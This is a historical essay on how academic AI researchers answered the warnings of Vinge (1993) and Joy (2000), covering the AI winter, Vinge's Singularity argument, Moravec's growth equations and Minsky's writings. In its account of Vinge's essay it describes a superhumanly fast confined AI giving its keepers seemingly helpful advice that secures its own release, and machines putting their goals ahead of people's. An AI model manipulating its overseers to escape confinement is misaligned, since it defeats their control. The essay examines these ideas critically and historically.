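# How Mainstream AI Researchers Answered Vernor Vinge's and Bill Joy's Warnings, 1993–2000

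## What was academic AI like when the warnings appeared?

In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) could make humans extinct. Both warnings were widely read, but neither man did research in artificial intelligence. AI researchers were the obvious people to judge whether machines could become so capable. Their field had recently gone through a boom, then a bust in which it lost money, members and standing.

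### Who counts as a mainstream AI researcher

Mainstream AI researchers, as the term is used here, worked in universities or large industrial laboratories and published in the field's main conferences and journals. Two general conferences had long dominated, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM: the meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's American scientific society, and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. Such venues were selective. Europe's main AI conference accepted 133 of 456 submissions in 1996, according to the minutes of ECCAI (1996), the European umbrella body. Holding office in a scientific society is another rough marker of standing. AAAI lists Patrick Hayes, Barbara Grosz, Randall Davis, David Waltz and Bruce Buchanan as its presidents for these years, and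 includes Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, two of the field's founders, for the early 1980s.

Computer scientists far outnumbered AI researchers, and many of them probably knew AI only from a few lectures. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that the two main American computing societies released a model curriculum in 1991 that gave AI and robotics nine lecture hours, the same as databases. Joy belongs in this larger group, since he made his name in operating systems. A reply to him from a specialist in networks or interfaces is weak evidence of what AI researchers thought, even if the reply is very good.

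Futurists wrote forecasts for the general public. Referees did not review these forecasts, and the futurists usually had no laboratory whose grants depended on AI's reputation. Futurists and mainstream AI researchers sometimes overlapped. Hans Moravec, for instance, built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and also wrote popular books about machines overtaking people.

The boundary of AI was also unclear on the technical side. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that many engineers who borrowed from statistics and pattern recognition did not consider themselves AI researchers. This was partly because AI had pushed them away. In *The Coevolution of AI and AAAI*, Mackworth (2005) recalled that the young field had attacked and excluded pattern recognition, neural networks "and even probability theory". The absence of a reply from the AAAI community therefore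 doesn't show what neural-network researchers thought, and some of them later became the most prominent people in AI.

### After the boom

The boom of the 1980s rested on expert systems, programs that apply a few hundred or a few thousand rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The best-known example, XCON, began with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's computers into exact configurations. The company claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. AI startups multiplied. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency (known in some years as ARPA), announced the Strategic Computing Program, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. Total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to the National Research Council.

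Companies that had bought software to automate expertise then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain its rules. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, an expense few other firms could afford. The makers of Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run the preferred language for AI programming, also went out of business, because cheaper general-purpose workstations did the job. The National Research Council singles out the workstations made by Sun Microsystems, whose chief scientist, Bill Joy, later warned about intelligent robots.

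Researchers had anticipated the slump. At AAAI's 1984 meeting, during the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott introduced a panel on "The Dark Ages of AI" and described a future in which every startup failed, the military program collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He noted that some people called this scenario the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Haigh, who recounts this in Communications of the ACM, thinks events followed McDermott's scenario closely and says a two-decade slump began at the end of the 1980s.

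According to AAAI's own records, its 1988 conference drew 5,588 paying attendees and 96 vendors. In AAAI's published breakdown by occupation, only 14 percent of attendees were research scientists and 8 percent were deans, professors or teachers. Most attendees had come because of the AI industry, and they stopped coming when it declined. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh's column in Communications of the ACM.

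On 25 March 1993, five days before Vinge's talk, the society's executive council met at Stanford, with McCarthy present. The minutes in AAAI (1993) record that exhibits revenue had "plummeted" and that membership had declined over the past two years, but they give no head count. Membership revenue for 1992 was $446,031, which would mean about 11,000 members if everybody had paid the standard $40. Students paid half and foreign members paid more, so this estimate is good only to an order of magnitude. The society had a fund balance of almost $7 million, but without interest, dividends and gains on securities, its 1992 surplus of $175,442 would have been a loss of about $290,000.

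Research funding changed in purpose as well as amount. DARPA's Strategic Computing program was meant to give the armed services an assistant for pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles, but contractors struggled to meet its milestones. DARPA gave up on the vehicle at the end of 1987. In the 1990s the agency divided its AI funding among programs that each aimed at a specific application. One of them, Intelligent Systems and Software, received roughly $60 million in 1995 for applied work in support of military objectives. According to the National Research Council, the information-sciences budget, which covered DARPA's remaining basic research in AI along with other subjects, shrank from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. Researchers whose ideas had no application within ten years had fewer places to seek funding.

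Academic AI had lost prestige and easy money, but it still had professors, students, journals and conferences. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers for other areas, although grants became harder to get, which hurt graduate students and postdocs. In *Artificial intelligence in perspective*, Bobrow (1993) counted almost 2,400 pages in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1991, up from 300 in 1970, though that count stops just as the slump was setting in. Expert systems were also still being sold, and a 1997 review cited by the National Research Council put their North American market at roughly $250 million.

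Academic AI had also become careful about promises. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalled that worry about an AI winter continued during her AAAI presidency from 1993 to 1995. She described the main task as charting a path for the field, including realistic predictions of what it could contribute in the coming decade.

### Narrower problems and better measurements

In 1991, two years before Vinge's talk, Rodney Brooks, a robot builder at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained of a "retreat into specialized subproblems" in AI. He wrote, "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more," in a paper that Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM. Brooks wanted robots that got their intelligence from dealing directly with the world, as insects do. He took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997.

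Much of the retreat was productive. Older AI systems had mostly reasoned in logic, where a statement is either true or false. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed an alternative during the 1980s and published the main book on it in 1988. In his Bayesian networks, each node represents something that may or may not be true, the links record how strongly one thing bears on another, and a new observation at one node changes the probabilities at the others. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig emphasized such methods in their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which quickly became the standard one. Their ideal "agent" acts on incomplete information to get the best expected result.

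Language research changed in a similar way, largely through methods from outside AI. A group at IBM had dropped hand-written grammar and trained a statistical model on huge quantities of text to guess each word partly from the words before it. By about 1992 statistical parsing was mainstream. DARPA and the federal standards bureau ran annual evaluations in which every speech laboratory tackled the same tasks. The National Research Council credits these evaluations with spreading good techniques quickly, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches people tried. In 1997 the company Dragon Systems released a program that took continuous dictation with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, had a similarly modest success in 1996, when Bell Laboratories' digit reader went into commercial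 check-reading machines.

These advances were real and quantified, but they gave researchers little reason to think about machines with general intelligence. In 1994 Haigh, then a student, profiled the AI group at the University of Manchester. Its professor, David Brée, told him that AI was mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three islands of success.

The public had a different picture of AI, especially after May 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The National Research Council noted that almost every major American newspaper, news magazine and television news program covered the match and AI research in general. Yet Deep Blue could only play chess, which fit the decade's pattern of work on single tasks with unambiguous scores. Readers could take its victory as a sign that superhuman intelligence was approaching, or as proof of how far a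 machine could get without intelligence.

### What would count as a research agenda

For the purpose of judging the response to Vinge and Joy, a research agenda needs three things: problems written down clearly enough for somebody to make progress on them; people working on those problems and venues that publish the results; and funding.

In April 1994, a year after Vinge's talk, AAAI held a meeting at the suggestion of two ARPA officials to help the agency define an agenda for basic AI research. The resulting report, *A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis 1994), gives a good picture of the field at the time. It set out seven areas of research, including machine learning, perception, planning, collaboration between agents, and reasoning under uncertainty, and for most of them it described the existing techniques and open questions. Thirteen researchers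 from universities, industry and government laboratories sat on the committee, and AAAI's fellows and officers commented on a draft. ARPA, the intended reader, was the field's largest funder and was already paying for work on several of the same subjects, though from a shrinking budget.

None of the seven areas concerned machines more intelligent than people, or how to keep control of them. The word "safely" appears in its ordinary engineering sense, in statements that robots should move safely among people and that researchers should learn when they can safely use an approximate method. The committee expected robot teams to work under human supervision, and presented it as progress that robots would evolve from "objects that must be strictly controlled to objects that can be managed". It put the full versions of its proposed systems, such as software that could serve as a long-term member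 of a design team, at least one to two decades away. A committee member who took Vinge's thirty-year forecast seriously, with its end date of 2023, would have had to believe that superhuman intelligence might follow within about ten or twenty years of a competent project assistant.

Researchers could respond to a warning in several ways without forming a research agenda. Silence, meaning no published reply, is probably the most common response. It is hard to interpret, because a silent researcher may never have seen the essay, may have thought it foolish, or may have worried in private. Some researchers may dismiss a warning without engaging its reasoning, for instance by calling it science fiction. Others may give reasons to doubt one of its premises, such as the claim that computing power will go on doubling. A researcher may also accept enough of the warning to study how the harm could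 come about or how to prevent it, but one person's paper is not an agenda if it attracts neither colleagues nor funding. Argued disagreement is not a lesser response than working on the problem, because if the objection is sound, there may be no problem to work on.

### Chronology, 1983–2000

- **January 1983:** *Omni* magazine prints a short opinion column that Vinge, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", his name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over technical progress. (History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* puts the column in January 1993, ten years too late.)
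- **30–31 March 1993:** Vinge presents "The Coming Technological Singularity" at the VISION-21 symposium, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored.
- **Winter 1993:** *Whole Earth Review* prints a slightly changed version.
- **September 1994:** *AI Magazine* publishes the report to ARPA.
- **1995:** The first edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook appears.
- **May 1997:** Deep Blue defeats Kasparov.
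- **1998–1999:** Moravec's *Robot* and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* bring forecasts of superhuman machines to general readers.
- **April 2000:** *Wired* publishes Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". In the same month the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brings Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec and others together at Stanford University to debate whether robots will replace humanity by 2100.
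- **July 2000:** Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, outside any university.

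## What did Vinge argue in 1993?

Vinge had been making his argument for about a decade before he took it to NASA. In a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints in part, he traced it to a "scientific panel" in 1982. It occurred to him there that once a machine matched human intelligence, people would no longer be the source of new ideas, and what followed would be partly unknowable to them. He recalled first using the term "technological singularity" at that panel.

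Some later accounts place that panel at AAAI's 1982 conference. If they are right, mainstream AI researchers could have heard the idea eleven years before the NASA talk. The accounts may well be true, but they remain unconfirmed. Vinge didn't name the conference in the interview, and *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites his 1983 column in *Omni* but doesn't mention the panel. His own list of his nonfiction and talks starts with the same column, and the only AI conference on it is a 2010 meeting on applications of AI.

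The *Omni* column ran to about 900 words. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. Writing partly as a novelist, he said that a story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces today's warnings of extinction to this column, but the sentences it quotes from Vinge are about incomprehension and don't mention deaths. He explicitly mentioned extinction in the 1993 essay.

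### Four routes and one trend

Vinge thought technology could produce greater-than-human intelligence in four ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they could be considered superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the brain itself.

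Vinge counted the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But he also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and a 2013 reprint of the essay includes his comment that the fourth does too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four would slow down together, so having four routes justifies less confidence than it would if they were independent.

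The forecast also rests on the steady improvement of computer hardware over several decades, for which Vinge cited Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, "largely" because of this trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same promise for the previous thirty, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't explain how he arrived at either year or attach a probability to the range.

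Vinge thought that writing the software would probably be a tricky process with many false starts, so he expected self-aware machines only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His forecast therefore combined a date for hardware parity, when a computer matches the brain's estimated raw processing power, with a further delay while somebody works out the software. He had a trend line for the hardware but nothing comparable for the software, which AI researchers worked on and had recently found much harder than they had promised.

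### The runaway

Vinge based his account of what would happen next on the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

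Vinge thought that Good had understood runaway growth in machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that the kind of machine Good described would not be a human tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Vinge supported his prediction of runaway progress with an analogy from evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tested in the world. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that an intelligence able to run these mental tests much faster still would be as far from people as people are from other animals. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come in the next century.

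Vinge wrote that he saw no reason why progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter timescale. He gave no equations, but an invented example shows what this claim requires. Suppose the first superhuman machine takes two years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Any number of generations would then fit within four years. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the extra difficulty outweighs the extra intelligence, the intervals get longer and progress slows down, even though the machines keep getting better. Vinge's essay contains no evidence, beyond the analogy, that the intervals would shorten instead.

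Vinge also warned that the start of the Singularity might surprise even the researchers responsible, who would protest that their earlier models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been adjusting some parameters. Until then, he expected critics of machine intelligence to get good press, because nobody was likely to build a human-level mind on hardware weaker than a brain. His forecast was therefore hard to test in the 1990s, since someone who thought him completely wrong would also have predicted a decade of unimpressive AI.

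Vinge expected some earlier signs. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever more quickly, though ordinary technical progress could also produce both.

### How far away was hardware parity?

The essay comes closest to surveying expert opinion in its account of an August 1992 workshop on "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The host, Thinking Machines Corporation, made supercomputers that split a problem among many processors working in parallel. According to MIT Technology Review's *Thinking Machines* (2006), Danny Hillis co-founded the company while a student at MIT, and it set out to build the world's first artificial intelligence.

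Vinge acknowledged that people who attended a workshop with that title would not have much time for arguments against machine intelligence. He had in mind the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued, on different grounds, that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. The participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than biological tissue, but they disagreed widely about how much computing power a brain has:

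- A minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, meaning that the brain was at most a thousand times more powerful.
- Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away, which puts it between 2002 and 2032.
- Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than researchers generally believed. In that case, Vinge wrote, the hardware might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short, a factor of ten billion.

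How much these differences matter depends on how fast computers improve. Closing a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 10 doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024, and closing a gap of ten orders takes about 33. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a common reading of Moore's law at the time, the smaller gap would take 15 years to close and the larger about 50. The table shows how the date of hardware parity depends on the doubling time.

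| Gap in 1992 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three orders of magnitude | 10 | 2002 | 2007 | 2012 |
| Ten orders of magnitude | 33 | 2025 | 2042 | 2058 |

At 18 months per doubling, the optimistic minority's date of 2007 falls inside the majority's range, so the two groups hardly disagreed. The majority's range is very wide because it corresponds to a gap of two to eight orders of magnitude. Its later end, 2032, falls outside Vinge's window, and he expected the software to take longer than the hardware. A participant could therefore have held the majority view and still thought Vinge's latest date, 2030, was too early, so this evidence doesn't fully support his confidence in that date.

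The evidence is also thin. Vinge cited a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and didn't say how many people attended, who they were or how many belonged to each group.

Vinge said that if the ten-order gap was real, there might never be a Singularity. The gap alone would only delay hardware parity until about 2042, but he also assumed that chip design would become too complex for people to manage and that they would fail to automate it. Hardware improvement would then begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers and probably a golden age, but nothing would ever wake up. This leveling off is the closest he came to naming an observation that would count against his prediction. In this scenario, design becomes harder faster than designers improve, which would also stop the runaway.

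In a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, Vinge discussed several futures without a Singularity. But Brand reports in *Non-Singularity scenarios* that Vinge began by saying he still thought a Singularity within a few decades was the most likely outcome.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent or contain it

Vinge argued that if the Singularity was possible, it would happen, even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that banned such advances would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

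This argument about incentives has some force, because each step toward the Singularity would look like an ordinary improvement to a useful product. But Vinge stated it with much more certainty than his reasons justified. The only prohibition he mentioned was the fictional ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He didn't consider whether governments could agree on limits and check on one another, or whether they had ever held back from a useful weapon. His argument is also strongest when every competitor expects to benefit. If the first superhuman machine would escape its makers' control, building it first would be much less attractive, and a government that understood this would have some reason to stop.

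He then turned to Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* introduced many readers to nanotechnology. According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences would be available in the near future and that they threatened the human status quo. But Drexler thought people could constrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, then examine their results and use those results safely.

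Vinge's objection to physical confinement was mainly about speed. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only a limited data connection to keepers who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that a prisoner who had years, by the prisoner's own clock, could give the keepers advice that seemed helpful and also led to the prisoner's release.

Vinge used the term **weak superhumanity** for a mind of human quality that runs faster than a human's. A mind running a million times faster would do about 2,700 years of thinking in one outside day. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but at that speed three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years to think.

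The same ratio also makes conversation very slow for the prisoner. If a keeper spends one minute reading a message, the prisoner waits almost two years, so a few years of the prisoner's time would allow only two or three exchanges. Vinge's example works better over days or weeks of outside time, which is still quick for the keepers. It also requires keepers who act on what they are told. Drexler wanted people to examine the results before using them, and Vinge in effect assumed that the slower mind would miss something. That assumption is reasonable, but he supported it only with a thought experiment.

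**Strong superhumanity** would mean better thinking as well as faster thinking. Vinge illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running very fast. Sped up a million times, a dog could live through a thousand years in under nine hours, but he doubted that it would reach a single human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would compare to a human mind much as a human mind compares to a dog's. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after superintelligence arrived.

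Vinge had a different objection to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, and that human competition would then favor the more dangerous version. He didn't argue that a machine would break the rules. His objection therefore depends on his claim about competition and on how much safety rules would reduce capability, which nobody had measured in 1993.

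### What he thought was at stake

Vinge predicted in his abstract that the human era would end "shortly after" the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He listed physical extinction as only one possibility and said that it might not be the scariest. He thought minds of roughly human ability would still be useful, as components of larger minds or as controllers inside machines. Some might do nothing but process signals. Others might be quite humanlike, but with a single-minded dedication that people in 1993 would have treated as mental illness.

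Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. People might become their own successors and live as long as they liked, but a mind that lives for thousands of years has to grow or repeat itself, and after enough growth it may have little in common with the person it started as. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would not fit ordinary ideas of a self. Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to judge as simply good or evil. The essay is stranger than a plain warning of extinction, and harder for a scientist to answer, because so much of it concerns what people would count as survival.

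### What he asked researchers to do

Vinge thought the Singularity was unavoidable, so he looked for ways to influence how it began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that the right push might not be clear. He proposed intelligence amplification (IA), which means using computers, networks and interfaces to raise human intellectual ability. He expected IA to be a much easier route than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Even in 1993, he wrote, somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

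He listed seven projects that he said fitted within existing computer science departments:

- combine human intuition with machine search on problems that researchers usually leave to the machine alone, with displays that let a person steer;
- build art tools that merge the abilities of artist and computer, where existing ones mostly saved labor;
- let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments;
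- make interfaces that don't tie the user to a desk;
- design decision-support systems that take guidance from the user as well as giving answers;
- use local networks to make groups more effective than their individual members;
- treat the worldwide Internet as a combined human and machine tool.

Vinge thought the Internet project was moving fastest and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. He also suggested more biological work, including direct links to the brain and prosthetic limbs that connect nerves to silicon. He noted that a brain link carrying only 100 bits a second would be very useful to stroke victims.

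These are sensible projects, and several were already under way. Vinge said that mobile interfaces had obvious economic advantages and that software for groups was a popular commercial pursuit, so a researcher could work on either without having heard of the Singularity. Most of the projects were suited to specialists in interfaces and networks. Vinge said he did not want AI research to be ignored or to get less money, but he gave AI researchers few problems of their own. None of his projects concerned how to confine a machine, how to give it rules that would hold, or how to tell whether the runaway had begun.

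Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would prove clearly safer than AI, and he admitted that it hadn't. He was sure only that IA projects were worth considering and might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human one.

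### Who would have read it

Vinge first presented his argument at a symposium about space. According to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), the meeting was meant to encourage interdisciplinary thinking about the science and technology needed to explore and develop space over the next thousand years. Vinge seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that he would be more comfortable viewing the Singularity from a thousand years away than from twenty. The other keynote speakers were Moravec, the planetary scientist Carol Stoker and Myron Krueger, an artist who worked on virtual reality. Of the four, only Moravec belonged to mainstream AI or robotics, and he already agreed with much of what Vinge said.

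The organizers also advertised online. Schilling (1992), in *Announcement and CFP*, invited readers of a graphics and visualization newsgroup, and Chen (1992), in *Vision 21 Symposium Announcement and Call for Papers*, invited readers of the virtual-reality newsgroup sci.virtual-worlds. Both groups suit a symposium with "Cyberspace" in its title, though the organizers may have advertised to AI researchers too. NASA published the 274-page proceedings, and Vinge's talk was also available from the agency's technical reports server.

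The essay reached a wider public through *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine that grew out of the counterculture's *Whole Earth Catalog*. The magazine's version, Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), took up eight pages and came with an introduction by Stewart Brand, the *Catalog*'s founder. Brand presented Vinge as a science-fiction author whose story "True Names" had inspired pioneers of the online world, and mentioned his new Hugo Award. The last page included a review of Vinge's latest novel, so the magazine's readers encountered the argument as the work of a novelist.

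AI researchers had access to Vinge's essay. He allowed anybody to copy the complete text, and Moravec's web pages at Carnegie Mellon carry a copy. But Vinge had not written it in the form that AI researchers were used to assessing. Nine of its thirty numbered sources are novels or stories. The list includes books by Minsky and Moravec, but no paper from AI's main conferences or journals.

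## How did AI researchers respond to Vinge?

Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky, two of the best-known people in AI and robotics, both wrote about the kind of future Vinge described, and neither argued that it was impossible. It is much harder to establish how their colleagues responded. That would require searching *AI Magazine*, the proceedings of the two main conferences, the journal *Artificial Intelligence* and the AI newsgroups from 1993 to 1999 for Vinge's name and the word "singularity". Without that search, any claim that the field's publications ignored Vinge, or any count of how often they cited him, would be a guess.

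Such a search would also need some judgment, because many of the hits for "singularity" would have nothing to do with Vinge. Roboticists use the word for a position in which a robot arm can no longer move in some direction, and mathematicians use it for a point where a function stops behaving normally. The search could also miss researchers who answered his argument without naming him.

AI researchers probably had their first chance to answer him in 1982. In a September 1998 email (included in a selection of posts, Finney, Hanson and colleagues 1998), Vinge mentioned a gentle version of the Singularity in which people and machines together become a superhuman organism. He recalled that somebody in the audience at AAAI's 1982 conference thought this had already happened, centuries ago. His recollection makes it much more likely that his 1982 panel took place at that conference, as later accounts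 say. The audience member's comment is also a decent objection, because if a society already counts as superhuman, the arrival of something superhuman need not end the human era.

Vinge also explained the Singularity to the San Diego chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, in February 1995. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, supposed that some of the audience were skeptical. Vinge wrote in 1998 that the doubt he heard most often in conversation was whether anybody could make a machine mind equivalent to a human one. AI researchers were well placed to raise that doubt, but he didn't say who had.

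Some evidence from the time suggests that published analysis was scarce. In September 1998 Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier done AI research at NASA, was arguing with people who expected a very fast Singularity. He asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review. But he was complaining about a lack of published defenses of the idea, which doesn't show that published rebuttals were also lacking.

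### Moravec's equations

Moravec kept his web copy of Vinge's essay among the companion material for the first chapter of his 1998 book *Robot*. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), he tried to work out mathematically what assumptions would lead to runaway progress.

Moravec's model has two quantities, the world's knowledge (W) and the speed of its computers (V). He first assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. He was thinking of independent inventions whose gains multiply. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip design that doubles the computation from the same number of parts together make a computer four times as effective. He then compared three ways of producing new knowledge. In the table, dW/dt is the rate at which knowledge grows, and times before the singularity are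 negative.

| Who produces knowledge | Growth of knowledge | Computer speed over time |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, at a steady pace | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers alone | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers together | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^−t − 1), infinite at t = 0 |

Once computers help produce knowledge, each advance makes them faster, which speeds up the next advance. In the third case, progress looks ordinary and steady for a long time before it accelerates sharply.

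Moravec thought his first assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. If computing power grows only in proportion to knowledge (V = W), progress is exponential and never reaches a singularity. If it grows as the square of knowledge, the singularity returns. He couldn't solve the cases in between at the time, but *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that any power above 1 produces a singularity, although it comes later as the power gets closer to 1.

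The result depends heavily on the power to which knowledge is raised, as an invented example shows. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 5 percent a year. If it grows in proportion to its square, the equation reaches infinity in 20 years. If the power is 1.1, it takes 200 years. If the power is exactly 1, knowledge keeps growing at 5 percent a year forever. Moravec had no measurement of the power, so his equations make Vinge's argument precise without showing that it is true. Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Vinge said he had never claimed that it would.

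Hanson (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, quotes an objection from Hal Finney, a participant in the same email discussions. Finney doubted that the growth of knowledge could stay proportional to total computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating ever more computers and people. In Moravec's later equation, that would lower the exponent, and there would be no singularity if it fell to 1 or below.

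Moravec was clearly untroubled by this. He described one of his solutions as having a "glorious singularity", and the page doesn't mention danger. His own forecasts were about robots and were slower than Vinge's. In June 1993, three months after the NASA symposium, Moravec (1993) wrote in *The Age of Robots* that he expected a thousandfold increase in computer power during the decade to make possible machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in *Scientific American*, Moravec (1999) wrote that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Vinge had said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030.

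### Minsky in 1984 and 1994

Minsky knew Vinge's work long before the NASA talk. His afterword to Vinge's story "True Names" is dated October 1984 (Minsky, 1984, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*). He later revised it considerably for the web, so the wording of the surviving online versions may differ from the printed book.

In the afterword, Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would tell a computer what they wanted, and large programs that understood their intentions would work out how to do it. Minsky thought this was risky because somebody who leaves the choice of method to a servant may discover too late that the servant misunderstood the goal. He added that people also deceive themselves about what they want, so better communication with the machine would not remove the risk.

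Minsky reserved the phrase "ultimate risk" for programs designed both to pursue goals and to make themselves more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". He wrote that it would take only "the slightest accident of careless design" for machines that strong to put their goals ahead of people's. Vinge's 1993 essay has no comparable account of how a machine with built-in goals might go wrong. He objected to built-in rules because competitors would leave them out. But Minsky illustrated the danger mainly with fictional examples, including Arthur C. Clarke's HAL and the villain of "True Names", and didn't turn it into a technical problem that a student could work on.

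Ten years later, Minsky (1994) was much more cheerful in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, published in *Scientific American*. He wrote that better health care had raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which seemed to be about 115 years. He thought people would replace worn-out organs, then add to their brains, and finally use nanotechnology to replace their brains altogether. He argued that a copy of a brain would not need every detail of the original, because each part only has to affect the other parts in the right way.

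Minsky supported this with a rough calculation about memory. Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research had reviewed experiments suggesting that people cannot learn and retain more than about two bits a second for long. At 12 hours a day for 100 years, that comes to roughly three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. The calculation covers what people can reproduce in memory tests. Minsky admitted that nobody had well-founded estimates for skills such as painting or skiing, but he saw no reason why they shouldn't have similar limits.

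Minsky expected that "mind-children", a term he took from Moravec, could think a million times faster than people, so half a minute would seem to them like a year. Vinge had used the same ratio to argue that nobody could keep such a mind locked up. Minsky saw the speed as one of the advantages of leaving biology behind, and he never asked whether these minds would do what people wanted.

Minsky's article did raise difficult questions about how many mind-children people should make, what they should know and who should decide. His only real caution about the technology was that people must take care with anything that can reproduce, including themselves. He calculated that an assembly machine able to copy itself once a week would have a billion copies within a year. But he answered the question in his title with "Yes, but they will be our children", and he rejected the division between "us"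 and "them" that a warning about replacement depends on.

Minsky didn't mention Vinge in the article or include him in its list of further reading. He may have changed his mind since 1984 and decided that self-improving programs were less dangerous than he had thought, or he may have left them out because the article was mostly about long life.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Hanson made the most organized attempt to get a reply to Vinge. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he complained that conversations about the Singularity were too wide-ranging for anyone to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, and 13 did. His advance notice, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998), limited comments to 1,500 words. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week public discussion followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for people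 who hoped technology would let them overcome limits such as aging. The movement's own magazine, Extropy Online, published the results.

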